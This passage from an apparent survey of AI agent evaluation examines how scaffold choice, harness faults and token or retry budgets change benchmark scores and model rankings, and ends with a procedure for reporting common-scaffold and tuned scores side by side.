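No scaffold was consistently best. Each had the highest pass rate with two of the models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied with the seventh. Averaged over all seven models, the scaffolds differed by at most 1.5 points. On the larger set of tasks, which allows a tighter estimate, eight of the twelve differences between two scaffolds with the same model were within 5 points, even allowing for uncertainty. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average over four models, although Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

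The two notable exceptions both involved OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode passed 70.1% of the larger set, while Claude Code passed 78.2% and mini-SWE-agent 79.3%. Much of the gap probably comes from the limit on response length. When a response hits the limit, Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of those failed. Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher limit, and the number of passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase fits this explanation but is not statistically significant.

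With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode passed 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. On the larger set, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart with this model. A developer who tested only one of these models, or only one set of tasks, could have concluded that OpenCode was clearly better or clearly worse.

In the paper, costs differed more between scaffolds than pass rates did. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in pass rate.

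Liu and Han tested three mature, widely used products. Their results show that good scaffolds for repairing software have become hard to tell apart by pass rate. A badly designed or connected scaffold could still do much worse.

### Successive releases and search strategies

If mature scaffolds perform alike, further work on one of them may not raise its score either. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* with Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. They ran 35 successive releases with the same fixed Qwen model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases had one of the best results. Token use rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The later releases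 sent longer instructions and took more turns.

With 50 tasks and two runs, the study could easily miss a modest improvement. Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that the two runs agreed closely enough to rule out chance as the cause of the ups and downs between releases. But 12.3% of tasks had different outcomes in the two runs, close to the 13% that Liu and Han found. A rough calculation from that figure suggests that 35 equally good releases would typically spread over about 10 points by chance alone. The actual spread was 16 points, so some releases were probably better than others, even though the scaffold didn't improve steadily.

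Two design choices may also have affected the result. Each attempt was limited to ten minutes, which could put later releases at a disadvantage because they take more turns. The team left out release v0.0.11 because a bug had made many of its tools unavailable. That makes sense when looking for a long-term trend, but it removes the release in which the scaffold probably made the most difference.

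*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared only the search strategies of six research agents. Each agent kept its own prompts, memory and method for deciding what to try next. The benchmark gave them all the same code editor, ran their experiments and chose the final version by its validation score. Each agent attempted 18 machine-learning research tasks three times each, using GPT-5.4 with a limit of 100 experiments per run.

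The score was the improvement over the starting code, as a fraction of the metric's full range. AI Scientist v2, which searches a tree of ideas in four stages, had the highest average at 0.193. Autoresearch, the simplest of the six, averaged 0.192. It makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the validation score improves. The other four averaged between 0.132 and 0.178, and the bottom two were AI Scientist v1 and AIRA, which uses a more theoretically grounded form of tree search. The choice of strategy therefore made some difference, but more complex strategies did not reliably score higher. Brilliantov and colleagues found much the same for their four search rules.

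Zou and colleagues suggest that the best strategy depends on the task. Autoresearch ranked first of seven agents on tasks where small changes often helped, but sixth on tasks where most changes failed. The seven include their own new agent, which starts like Autoresearch and switches to a broader search when it stops making progress. It averaged 0.208, but its small lead needs confirming on new tasks because they designed it after seeing the other agents' results and tested it on the same 18 tasks.

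The shared editor makes it easier to attribute a difference in results to the search strategy, but it also changes the agents. Zou and colleagues had to remove each agent's own editor and some supporting parts, and they note that their results may understate how well the original agents perform. The study is useful for designing a search procedure, but someone choosing a finished agent would learn more from a study like Liu and Han's, which ran the scaffolds nearly as users receive them.

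### Experiments in which the scaffold made a large difference

*Claw-SWE-Bench* suggests the opposite. It contains 350 real GitHub issues in eight programming languages and tests general-purpose assistants such as OpenClaw, which people also use for email, browsing and other everyday work. Zheng and colleagues ran seven scaffolds with each of three models. Every scaffold had the same task prompt and environment, and up to an hour per task.

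With GLM 5.1, the share of issues solved ranged from 62.9% for GenericAgent to 73.1% for Hermes Agent. The difference was wider with Qwen 3.6-flash: GenericAgent solved 38.5% and Hermes Agent 62.8%. However, much of the spread with GLM 5.1 comes from GenericAgent and Meta-Harness, which started as a copy of GenericAgent. The other five scaffolds scored between 68.7% and 73.1%, a range similar to the one Liu and Han found among production scaffolds.

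The code that connects the assistant to the benchmark had the largest effect. With GLM 5.1, the assistant solved 19.3% of issues using a minimal version of this code and 71.2% using the full version. With the minimal version, 69.1% of the submitted patches (files listing the changes to the code) were in a form the grader couldn't apply to the repository. Among the patches that did apply, about 63% solved the issue, compared with about 72% for the full version. Most of the 52-point gap therefore came from patches that couldn't be applied, and the model was solving far more issues than the lower score suggests.

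Sydney Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a small model with a context window of only 20,000 tokens, which a few long files can fill. Adding a package that manages what stays in the window raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169 tasks (25% to 43%). Liu and Han cite this experiment as evidence that individual parts of a scaffold matter when the model is tightly constrained.

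Other comparisons that held the model fixed found very different gaps between scaffolds. In *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the scores of six scaffolds spanned 23.8 points. In *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), five scaffolds spanned 4.9 points with one model, while twelve models spanned 16.8 points in one scaffold. Most studies of this kind ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, so part of each spread is probably due to chance.

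### What may reconcile the results

Many of the largest differences occurred when one scaffold lacked something basic. In the chat version of Brilliantov and colleagues' agent, the model couldn't run code itself. OpenCode abandoned overly long responses, and the minimal connection in *Claw-SWE-Bench* made most of the patches invalid. All three of Liu and Han's scaffolds gave the model a command line and could deliver a valid patch, so they had less room to differ.

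A missing tool matters less if the model can do the same job another way. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the command line in another. In both tests, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its normal result on the 45 hard tasks.

Model strength seems to determine whether extra structure helps. MLEvolve's search procedure gave Gemma 4 31B a better percentile rank than Malena did, but it did not do the same for stronger models. GenericAgent was 8 points behind OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 and 22 points behind with Qwen 3.6-flash, which suggests that GLM 5.1, the stronger model, made up for more of the scaffold's weaknesses. Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that this is because developers now train models inside coding environments, where the models learn to plan, test and debug without outside direction. The difference between the preview and final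 releases of DeepSeek V4 fits this hypothesis, since the final releases had much more training of this kind.

A stronger model can also widen the gap between scaffolds. In the Malena study, medal rates differed across scaffolds by 4.4 points with Gemma 4 31B and by 38.1 points with GLM 5.2. Gemma won few medals in any scaffold, so there was little room for a difference. GLM 5.2 could win many medals in a good scaffold but far fewer in a poor one.

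How well a model fits a scaffold may also matter. Liu and Han cite Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), who found that models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Before fine-tuning, the same models varied much less between scaffolds. A developer that trains a model in its own scaffold could therefore see a real advantage from that scaffold that wouldn't carry over to other models.

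Context limits matter most when the work doesn't fit in the window. Brilliantov and colleagues cut Malena's window from a million tokens to 64,000 on ten difficult competitions. The session then had to be summarised an average of 9.5 times per run, losing about three-quarters of its contents each time. The medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, but with 40 runs of each version the intervals overlap widely. GLM 5.2 performed fairly well with 64,000 tokens and standard summarisation, whereas Lewis's small model had less than a third as many tokens.

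Running out of context doesn't necessarily make an agent fail many more tasks, however. In one run with Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of mini-SWE-agent's 45 attempts on the hard tasks ended because the context window overflowed. The other two scaffolds summarise the conversation and almost never overflow, but they failed most of the same tasks. The model probably wouldn't have solved many of them with more context.

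Developers who see a large gain from a new scaffold can check which of these explanations applies. They can count how many of the baseline's attempts ended in an invalid submission, a cut-off response or a full context window, then fix those faults and rerun it. They can also add a plain coding session as a second baseline and repeat the comparison with a stronger model. If the gain disappears when the baseline works properly, the new scaffold may still be a better product than the old one, but its search procedure or team of agents didn't cause the gain.

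## Comparing models: one common scaffold or the best scaffold for each

A model can't attempt an agent benchmark without a scaffold, so anyone who ranks models has to choose one. Running every model in the same scaffold removes one difference between the systems, but that scaffold may suit some models better than others. Finding the best scaffold for each model comes closer to measuring its full ability, but the scores then also depend on how much work went into each search. The two methods can rank the same models differently.

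### The case for a common scaffold

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, argue that any comparison of models on agent tasks should hold the scaffold and the execution environment fixed. Otherwise a difference in scores may come from details that have little to do with the models' ability. One of their examples is the code that reads a model's tool calls. Some models write these calls in JSON, a structured text format, and occasionally add a stray comma. A strict scaffold treats the call as a failure, while a lenient one repairs it. Prompts also differ. The prompt in one function-calling benchmark has about 200 words and specifies only the output format, while the one in smolagents, an open-source scaffold from Hugging Face, has about 2,000 and includes worked examples and a planning procedure.

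One proposal is for benchmark authors to keep their own tasks, tools and environments but run them all through one shared scaffold, with smolagents as the suggested starting point. The specification would have version numbers, and nobody would directly compare scores from different versions. Vendors could develop commercial products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex however they liked, but evaluators wouldn't use them to rank models. Each vendor tunes its product for its own models, so testing a rival's model in Claude Code would mostly measure how well that model works with a scaffold tuned for other models.

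Zhu and colleagues compare the common scaffold to a wind tunnel, which fixes the air's speed, density and temperature so that engineers can measure the wing alone. But engineers test at several speeds, because one wing may be better at low speed and another at high speed. Comparing models on a single common scaffold is like testing wings at only one speed, since the models might rank differently on another scaffold.

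### The case for tuning the scaffold to each model

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools and scaffolds. A model that solves 60% of tasks in one scaffold can solve at least that many, and a better scaffold might reveal more. In symbols, if s stands for any scaffold that somebody could build for model m, and s₀ is the one the evaluator used, then

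$$\text{ability}(m)=\max_{s}\,\text{score}(m,s)\;\ge\;\text{score}(m,s_0)$$

This assumes that leaked answers or lucky runs haven't inflated the score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, treats its published results as lower bounds for this reason. It also cites a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

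Lower bounds alone can't establish which of two models is more capable. If model A can solve at least 60% of tasks and model B at least 55%, B may still be able to solve more. Tuning the scaffold is meant to bring each bound closer to the true value, but the ranking is fair only if both models get similar effort. In one study, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did less for the others. That makes sense if the aim is to find out how far the strongest models can go, but it could exaggerate their lead over the rest.

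### How a change of scaffold can reverse a ranking

A strong enough interaction between model and scaffold reverses the ranking, as in this invented example.

| | Scaffold P | Scaffold Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 60 | 50 |
| **Model B** | 52 | 58 |

Model A scores 60 in scaffold P and 50 in scaffold Q, while model B scores 52 in P and 58 in Q. A leads by 8 points in P, B leads by 8 in Q, and their averages tie at 55. If each model uses its better scaffold, A leads by 60 to 58. A paper that tested only P would report A as the better model, and repeating the runs in P would not show that the ranking reverses in Q.

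A factorial study runs every model in every scaffold. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) did this with six scaffolds and three open models small enough to run on a single GPU. Each combination made one attempt at each of the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the number of tasks each combination solved.

| Scaffold | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
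|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 63 | 42 | 54 |
| OpenCode | 61 | 51 | 44 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 57 | 49 | 22 |
| SWE-agent | 22 | 51 | 31 |
| Agentless | 39 | 23 | 17 |
| AutoCodeRover | 19 | 28 | 27 |
| *Average* | 43.5 | 40.7 | 32.5 |
| *Best* | 63 | 51 | 54 |

Qwen3-Coder-Next came first in four scaffolds and last in the other two. In SWE-agent it solved 29 fewer tasks than GLM-4.7-Flash, a gap too large to be due to chance alone. The model could solve many of these tasks but often failed to finish them in SWE-agent, which may explain the gap. In 95% of its failures there, it stalled, repeated useless actions or used up its budget before finishing, compared with 32% in OpenHands. Two Claude models classified the failures and agreed on 71% of them, so the exact shares are uncertain.

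Devstral-Small beat GLM-4.7-Flash in only one of six scaffolds, OpenHands, whose maintainers had helped to develop Devstral. An evaluator could reasonably have chosen OpenHands as the common scaffold because it is open source and widely used, but that choice would have given Devstral an advantage. Devstral's 12-task lead in OpenHands may be partly due to chance, but GLM led in all five other scaffolds, by 1 to 27 tasks. The ranking also depends on how scores are summarized, since GLM ranks second by average score and Devstral ranks second by best score.

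Some of the spread comes from how the team set up the scaffolds. They left out a testing stage from both Agentless and AutoCodeRover, and the step and time limits weren't equivalent across scaffolds. A different selection of scaffolds can produce a much smaller spread. Zhao and colleagues note that Qwen3-Coder-Next's reported scores on the full benchmark were between 70.6% and 71.3% in three scaffolds, whereas its score varied by 44 points in their own study.

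### When the order holds but the lead changes

Model rankings are more stable across scaffolds when the models are further apart in ability. In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built A2E, software that connects many benchmarks to many scaffolds through a shared interface. They used it to run GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 in nine scaffolds and reported scores on six benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher in 51 of the 54 comparisons.

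The three exceptions were all on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work that uses Elo ratings, as in chess. GLM-5.3's largest lead was 13.5 points, equivalent to winning about 52% of direct comparisons. The scaffold therefore hardly affected how these two models ranked.

On DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GLM-5.3 ranged from 18 to 52 points depending on the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 56.4% and 58.1% in every scaffold, while GLM-5.3 scored between 5.8% and 38.5%. GLM-5.3 scored about 6% in four scaffolds and more than 33% in four others. Such a sharp split looks more like a technical mismatch between the model and some of the scaffolds than a difference in research ability. Evaluators who see such a split should read the failed runs before publishing a ranking.

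The A2E results also suggest that a developer's own scaffold isn't always the best for its model. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Agents SDK had the highest score of the nine on τ³-bench, which tests customer service, but the lowest on GDPval. It solved 67.9% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 with OpenAI's scaffold and 76.5% with smolagents. Anyone who wants a model's best score has to try several scaffolds, including ones from other organisations.

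### Three scaffolds on general-assistant questions

Starace tested five models with different scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The planner-actor-rater scaffold gives the model three roles, and the rater can send an answer back for more work. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model writes a full plan before it gets any tools. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted every question three times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 86 harder questions (Level 2) for each company's strongest model.

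| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without faulty runs | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |

The last row is included because Anthropic's interface began returning an error code that its own software library couldn't read. The fault affected 314 attempts by Claude models, all in the two scaffolds with a planner. If these attempts count as wrong answers, GPT-5.5 leads in two scaffolds and Gemini in the third. If they are excluded, each scaffold has a different leader.

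Starace's headline result, a 28-point scaffold effect for Opus 4.7, also excludes the faulty attempts; including them reduces the effect to 14 points. Neither excluding nor including them is entirely fair. A software fault doesn't reflect the model's ability, but this one occurred after the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the conversation, so the affected attempts may have been longer than usual and involved harder questions.

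ReAct also had different tools (a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor), so the cleanest comparison is between the other two scaffolds. There too, the effect of the scaffold depended on the model. Moving from planner-actor-rater to planner-executor raised Gemini's score by 10.9 points and lowered that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, by 20.2. Neither 95% interval includes zero.

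Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Without the faulty runs, the prediction held for the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The choice of scaffold may therefore not matter less for better models, at least on tasks that are still difficult for them.

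Starace, however, cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which the order stayed stable even though the scores shifted. This fits the A2E results. In a long list of models, most pairs differ enough in strength to keep their order, while close neighbours may swap places.

### How a new scaffold solved CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Until December 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard compared models on it mainly in a common scaffold called CORE-Agent, which the leaderboard's team built with smolagents. Then Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, ran several Claude models in Claude Code. After the leaderboard's team checked the results, Kapoor (2025) reported them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

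| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |

Opus 4.5, the newest model, scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, in CORE-Agent but much higher in Claude Code. The benchmark had only 45 tasks and the team reported one run of each combination, so Opus 4.1's four-task lead in CORE-Agent may be chance. It is much harder to explain by chance why Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. Spending more on the model doesn't explain that gain, since the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a cost of $87 for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and at least $153 for its CORE-Agent runs, which scored 42%.

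Carlini also found mistakes in the grading. The team reviewed the answers by hand, accepted Opus 4.5's responses on eight affected tasks and removed a ninth task that depended on a dead web link. This raised the score from 78% to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. The 95% isn't comparable with the other models' scores, because the automatic grader may have rejected some of their correct answers too. The gap between 42% and 78% is the fair measure of the scaffold's effect, since both figures come from the original grading.

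Kapoor offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one. Either would be a problem for a permanent common scaffold. The leaderboard's team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely coupled, but after this result they began to consider looking for scaffolds that suit particular models. Zhu and colleagues cite the same leaderboard as evidence that a shared smolagents scaffold is practical, which it is, although in this case it understated the best model's performance by almost half.

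### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, originally ran every model in one minimal scaffold. Between moves, the model kept only the notes it chose to write and lost the rest of its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in this scaffold in July 2026, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

OpenAI then ran Sol with two features of its own interface, one that kept the model's reasoning between moves and one that summarised old context instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that commercial developers adapt scaffolds to each model, so a generic one gives an unrealistic picture. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official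 scores to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI and ARC Prize also disagreed about whether the standard scaffold was neutral, since it may have used an older kind of interface that put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

By September, ARC Prize was reporting two scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new model scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which uses context features that the model's developer designed. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Scores in the standard scaffold ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the model's reasoning effort, while scores with the adapter were at least 96.7% at every setting.

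According to ARC Prize, the standard scaffold compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools for managing context. In November, a different model came first with each scaffold.

| Model | Standard scaffold (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 97.7 |

The right-hand column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists Astra's adapter score and presumably Fable 5.2's. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives the standard scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). Astra's lead with the adapter means little, because ARC Prize uses a single run for each score and both models are so close to the maximum. Fable's lead of almost 9 points in the standard scaffold is more informative,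 but only for readers who care about performance under those restrictions.

Mixing the two conditions can also distort apparent progress over time. The results list puts GPT-5.6's 7.78% from July in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95% from September, but the first score comes from the standard scaffold and the second from the adapter. With the standard scaffold for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a similar point about the 99.9% that OpenAI publicised at the launch, but its title goes too far, because no adapter would have produced that score without GPT-6.

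### A case where the scaffold made little difference

METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an agent completes about half the time. It mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, a ReAct loop and Triframe. At each step, Triframe has the model propose several actions, rate them and carry out the best. Some readers suspected that specialised products would give much longer time horizons, so in February 2026 METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex.

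METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code might have needed more tokens than ReAct, so METR quadrupled Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens, but the estimate barely changed.

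The test has some limitations. METR describes its connections to the two products as rough, and it ran Codex with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the model made for it. METR doubts that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would matter in a comparison between models. Both products are also designed to work with a human user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply.

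METR and the CORE-Bench team both ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and got very different results, possibly because they used different baselines. METR compared Claude Code with a plain loop, while the CORE-Bench team compared it with CORE-Agent, which came with detailed instructions written for earlier models. Claude Code may be about as good as a plain loop, and CORE-Agent may be unusually bad for Opus 4.5. Liu and Han's finding that mature coding scaffolds perform about equally well fits this explanation. The tasks also differed, so running Opus 4.5 in a plain loop on CORE-Bench would help settle the question.

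The effect of METR's own scaffolds may still depend on the model. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. METR's main estimates use the better scaffold for each model, so they already involve a little tuning.

### Reporting both scores

Since neither method is enough alone, evaluators should publish one score from a common scaffold and one from a scaffold tuned for each model, along with the effort they spent on each model. The following procedure keeps the two scores comparable.

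1. Decide what tuning may include. ARC Prize's adapter allows a provider's context features, for example, but not tools for running code. When ARC Prize did give GPT-6 Astra such tools, it treated the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.
2. Choose the common scaffold before seeing any results. It should preferably be one that no developer of the competing models helped to build or used in training. If there is no such scaffold, use at least two with different origins.
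3. Run a few practice tasks with every model and read the failures. Fix faults such as unreadable tool calls before the main runs.
4. Give each model the same allowance for tuning, in engineer-days, number of scaffolds and model costs. Include a plain loop and the developer's own scaffold among the candidates, and use practice tasks that aren't in the test.
5. Freeze the best scaffold for each model and run it again on the test tasks. The score that won the selection is probably a little too high, because picking the best of several results also picks the luckiest.

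For the two invented models, with scaffold P as the common one, the report might look like this.

| Model | Common score | Tuned score | Scaffold chosen | Scaffolds tried | Engineer-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | P | 4 | 3 |
| B | 52 | 58 | Q | 4 | 3 |

Model A leads on both measures, but three days of work on each model reduced its lead from 8 points to 2. These scores give a buyer good reason to prefer A if they have to use P, but little reason if they can adapt the scaffold. If different models led the two columns, the evaluators should report both results and not name an overall winner. The effort columns matter just as much, because the tuned scores wouldn't be a fair comparison if the evaluators had spent three days on B and none on A.

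Evaluators who don't have the resources to tune every model can follow Starace's less demanding suggestion and run one alternative scaffold. The ranking depends on the scaffold if the order changes, and is somewhat more reliable if it doesn't. But one alternative can miss a reversal. In *Pairing Matters*, an evaluator who tried only OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent would have seen the same order twice and missed the reversal in SWE-agent.

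## Setting the token, attempt and money budget

Two agents can run the same model on the same tasks with very different budgets. Agents often succeed when they retry a task they failed, so a larger budget can raise an agent's score without any improvement in its design. Researchers who compare agents have to set each agent's budget and decide whether to measure it in tokens, attempts, steps or dollars.

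### What retries do to a score

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a reliable check shows whether an attempt succeeded. The agent fails only if all k attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)^k. The share of tasks it solves is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3, the agent solves 30% of tasks with one attempt, 51% with two and 83% with five. With a limit of five, it averages about 2.8 attempts per task because it stops as soon as it succeeds. A paper that allowed its own agent five attempts and a rival agent only one could report a 53-point gain even if the two agents were identical.

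Real attempts are correlated, mainly because some tasks are much harder than others. If an agent always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, retries add nothing. Most benchmarks fall between that case and full independence. From o1-preview's single-attempt score of 16.9% on MLE-bench, the formula predicts 77% after eight attempts, but the actual score was 34.1%. When difficulty varies between tasks, using the average p in the formula always overstates the gain.

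The formula also depends on the check. Without one, the agent has k candidate answers and no way to tell which is right, and choosing at random leaves its success rate at 30%. A majority vote can help with short answers, provided the right answer is more common than any wrong one. An imperfect check gives some of the benefit. If the tests accept one in ten wrong solutions, five attempts solve 73% of tasks. Because the agent stops at the first solution that passes, more attempts can't raise the share above 81%.

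### Simple retries against elaborate agents

The demand that agent comparisons control for cost comes largely from *AI agents that matter*, a July 2024 paper by five Princeton researchers. They reran three well-known coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. All three agents run the model's code on example tests. When a test fails, LDB debugs the program, Reflexion has the model write about what went wrong, and LATS searches through alternative solutions.

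The team compared them with three much simpler methods. *Retry* calls GPT-4 again, up to five times, if its code fails the example tests. *Warming* also gradually raises the temperature, which makes the model's output more varied. *Escalation* starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The table gives averages over five runs, and costs cover all 164 problems.

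| Method | Solved (%) | Cost (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 85.0 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6 | 1.93 |
| LDB, GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 | 91.0 | 2.19 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2 | 2.45 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0 | 2.51 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8 | 3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3 | 6.36 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0 | 134.50 |

Warming did about as well as the best elaborate agent for less than half the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. The researchers knew of no earlier paper that had compared a new agent with any of these three simple methods on HumanEval, so there was little evidence that planning or reflection had caused the reported gains.

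Retrying raised GPT-4's score by only 2.4 points, although independent attempts and a perfect check for correct answers would have solved nearly every problem. The model tends to repeat its answers at temperature zero, and the example tests don't catch every mistake. HumanEval was also nearly solved, which left little room for a better agent to score higher. The researchers acknowledge that debugging and reflection may help on harder tasks.

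"AI Agents That Matter" argues that even researchers with no interest in cost should control for it, because retries can raise accuracy without any new idea. Researchers testing a new scaffold can give the old one the same total budget, spend it on retries and see how much of the new scaffold's gain remains.

### The AI Security Institute's budget sweeps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how scores change over a wide range of budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks, using up to 100 tasks per benchmark and one plain ReAct scaffold.

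Each model made ten runs per task. In five of them, the agent learned whether each submitted answer was right, and in the other five it learned only that the answer had been saved. Each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the context grew too long, the scaffold replaced older parts with a summary. The agent could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if it kept submitting essentially the same one.

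For every run, the team recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first reached its best score, so a single long run shows what the agent would have scored at every smaller budget. Any correct submission counted, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. The curves therefore apply only if somebody can pick out the right answer. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks.

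The table compares the study's limits with the budgets that published evaluations usually allow. The gains are averages over the six models.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Study limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
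| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual limits are already generous. The gains are larger from a lower starting point. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on these two benchmarks. It gives about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, where the limit for Humanity's Last Exam was 5 million. (The summary doesn't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points.)

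On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and the agents had no tools on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues add that the scaffold or the grading may also have hidden some improvement.

The strongest effects were in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with less than 30 million tokens.

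Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. On 78 cybersecurity tasks from AISI and 211 software tasks from METR, agents needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long. The token limit therefore affects estimates of an agent's time horizon. AISI defines this as the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. For the strongest models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

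The token budget also affects the estimated pace of progress. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, a horizon that doubled every eight months at the lower budget would double every five months at the higher one.

These horizon estimates are rough. In May 2026 AISI said it had kept the 2.5-million-token cap because, without it, recent models succeeded too often to calculate a horizon. The longest estimates depended on only six tasks of eight hours or more. The July figures come from a statistical fit, and a 14-hour horizon is near the limit of what such a test suite can measure.

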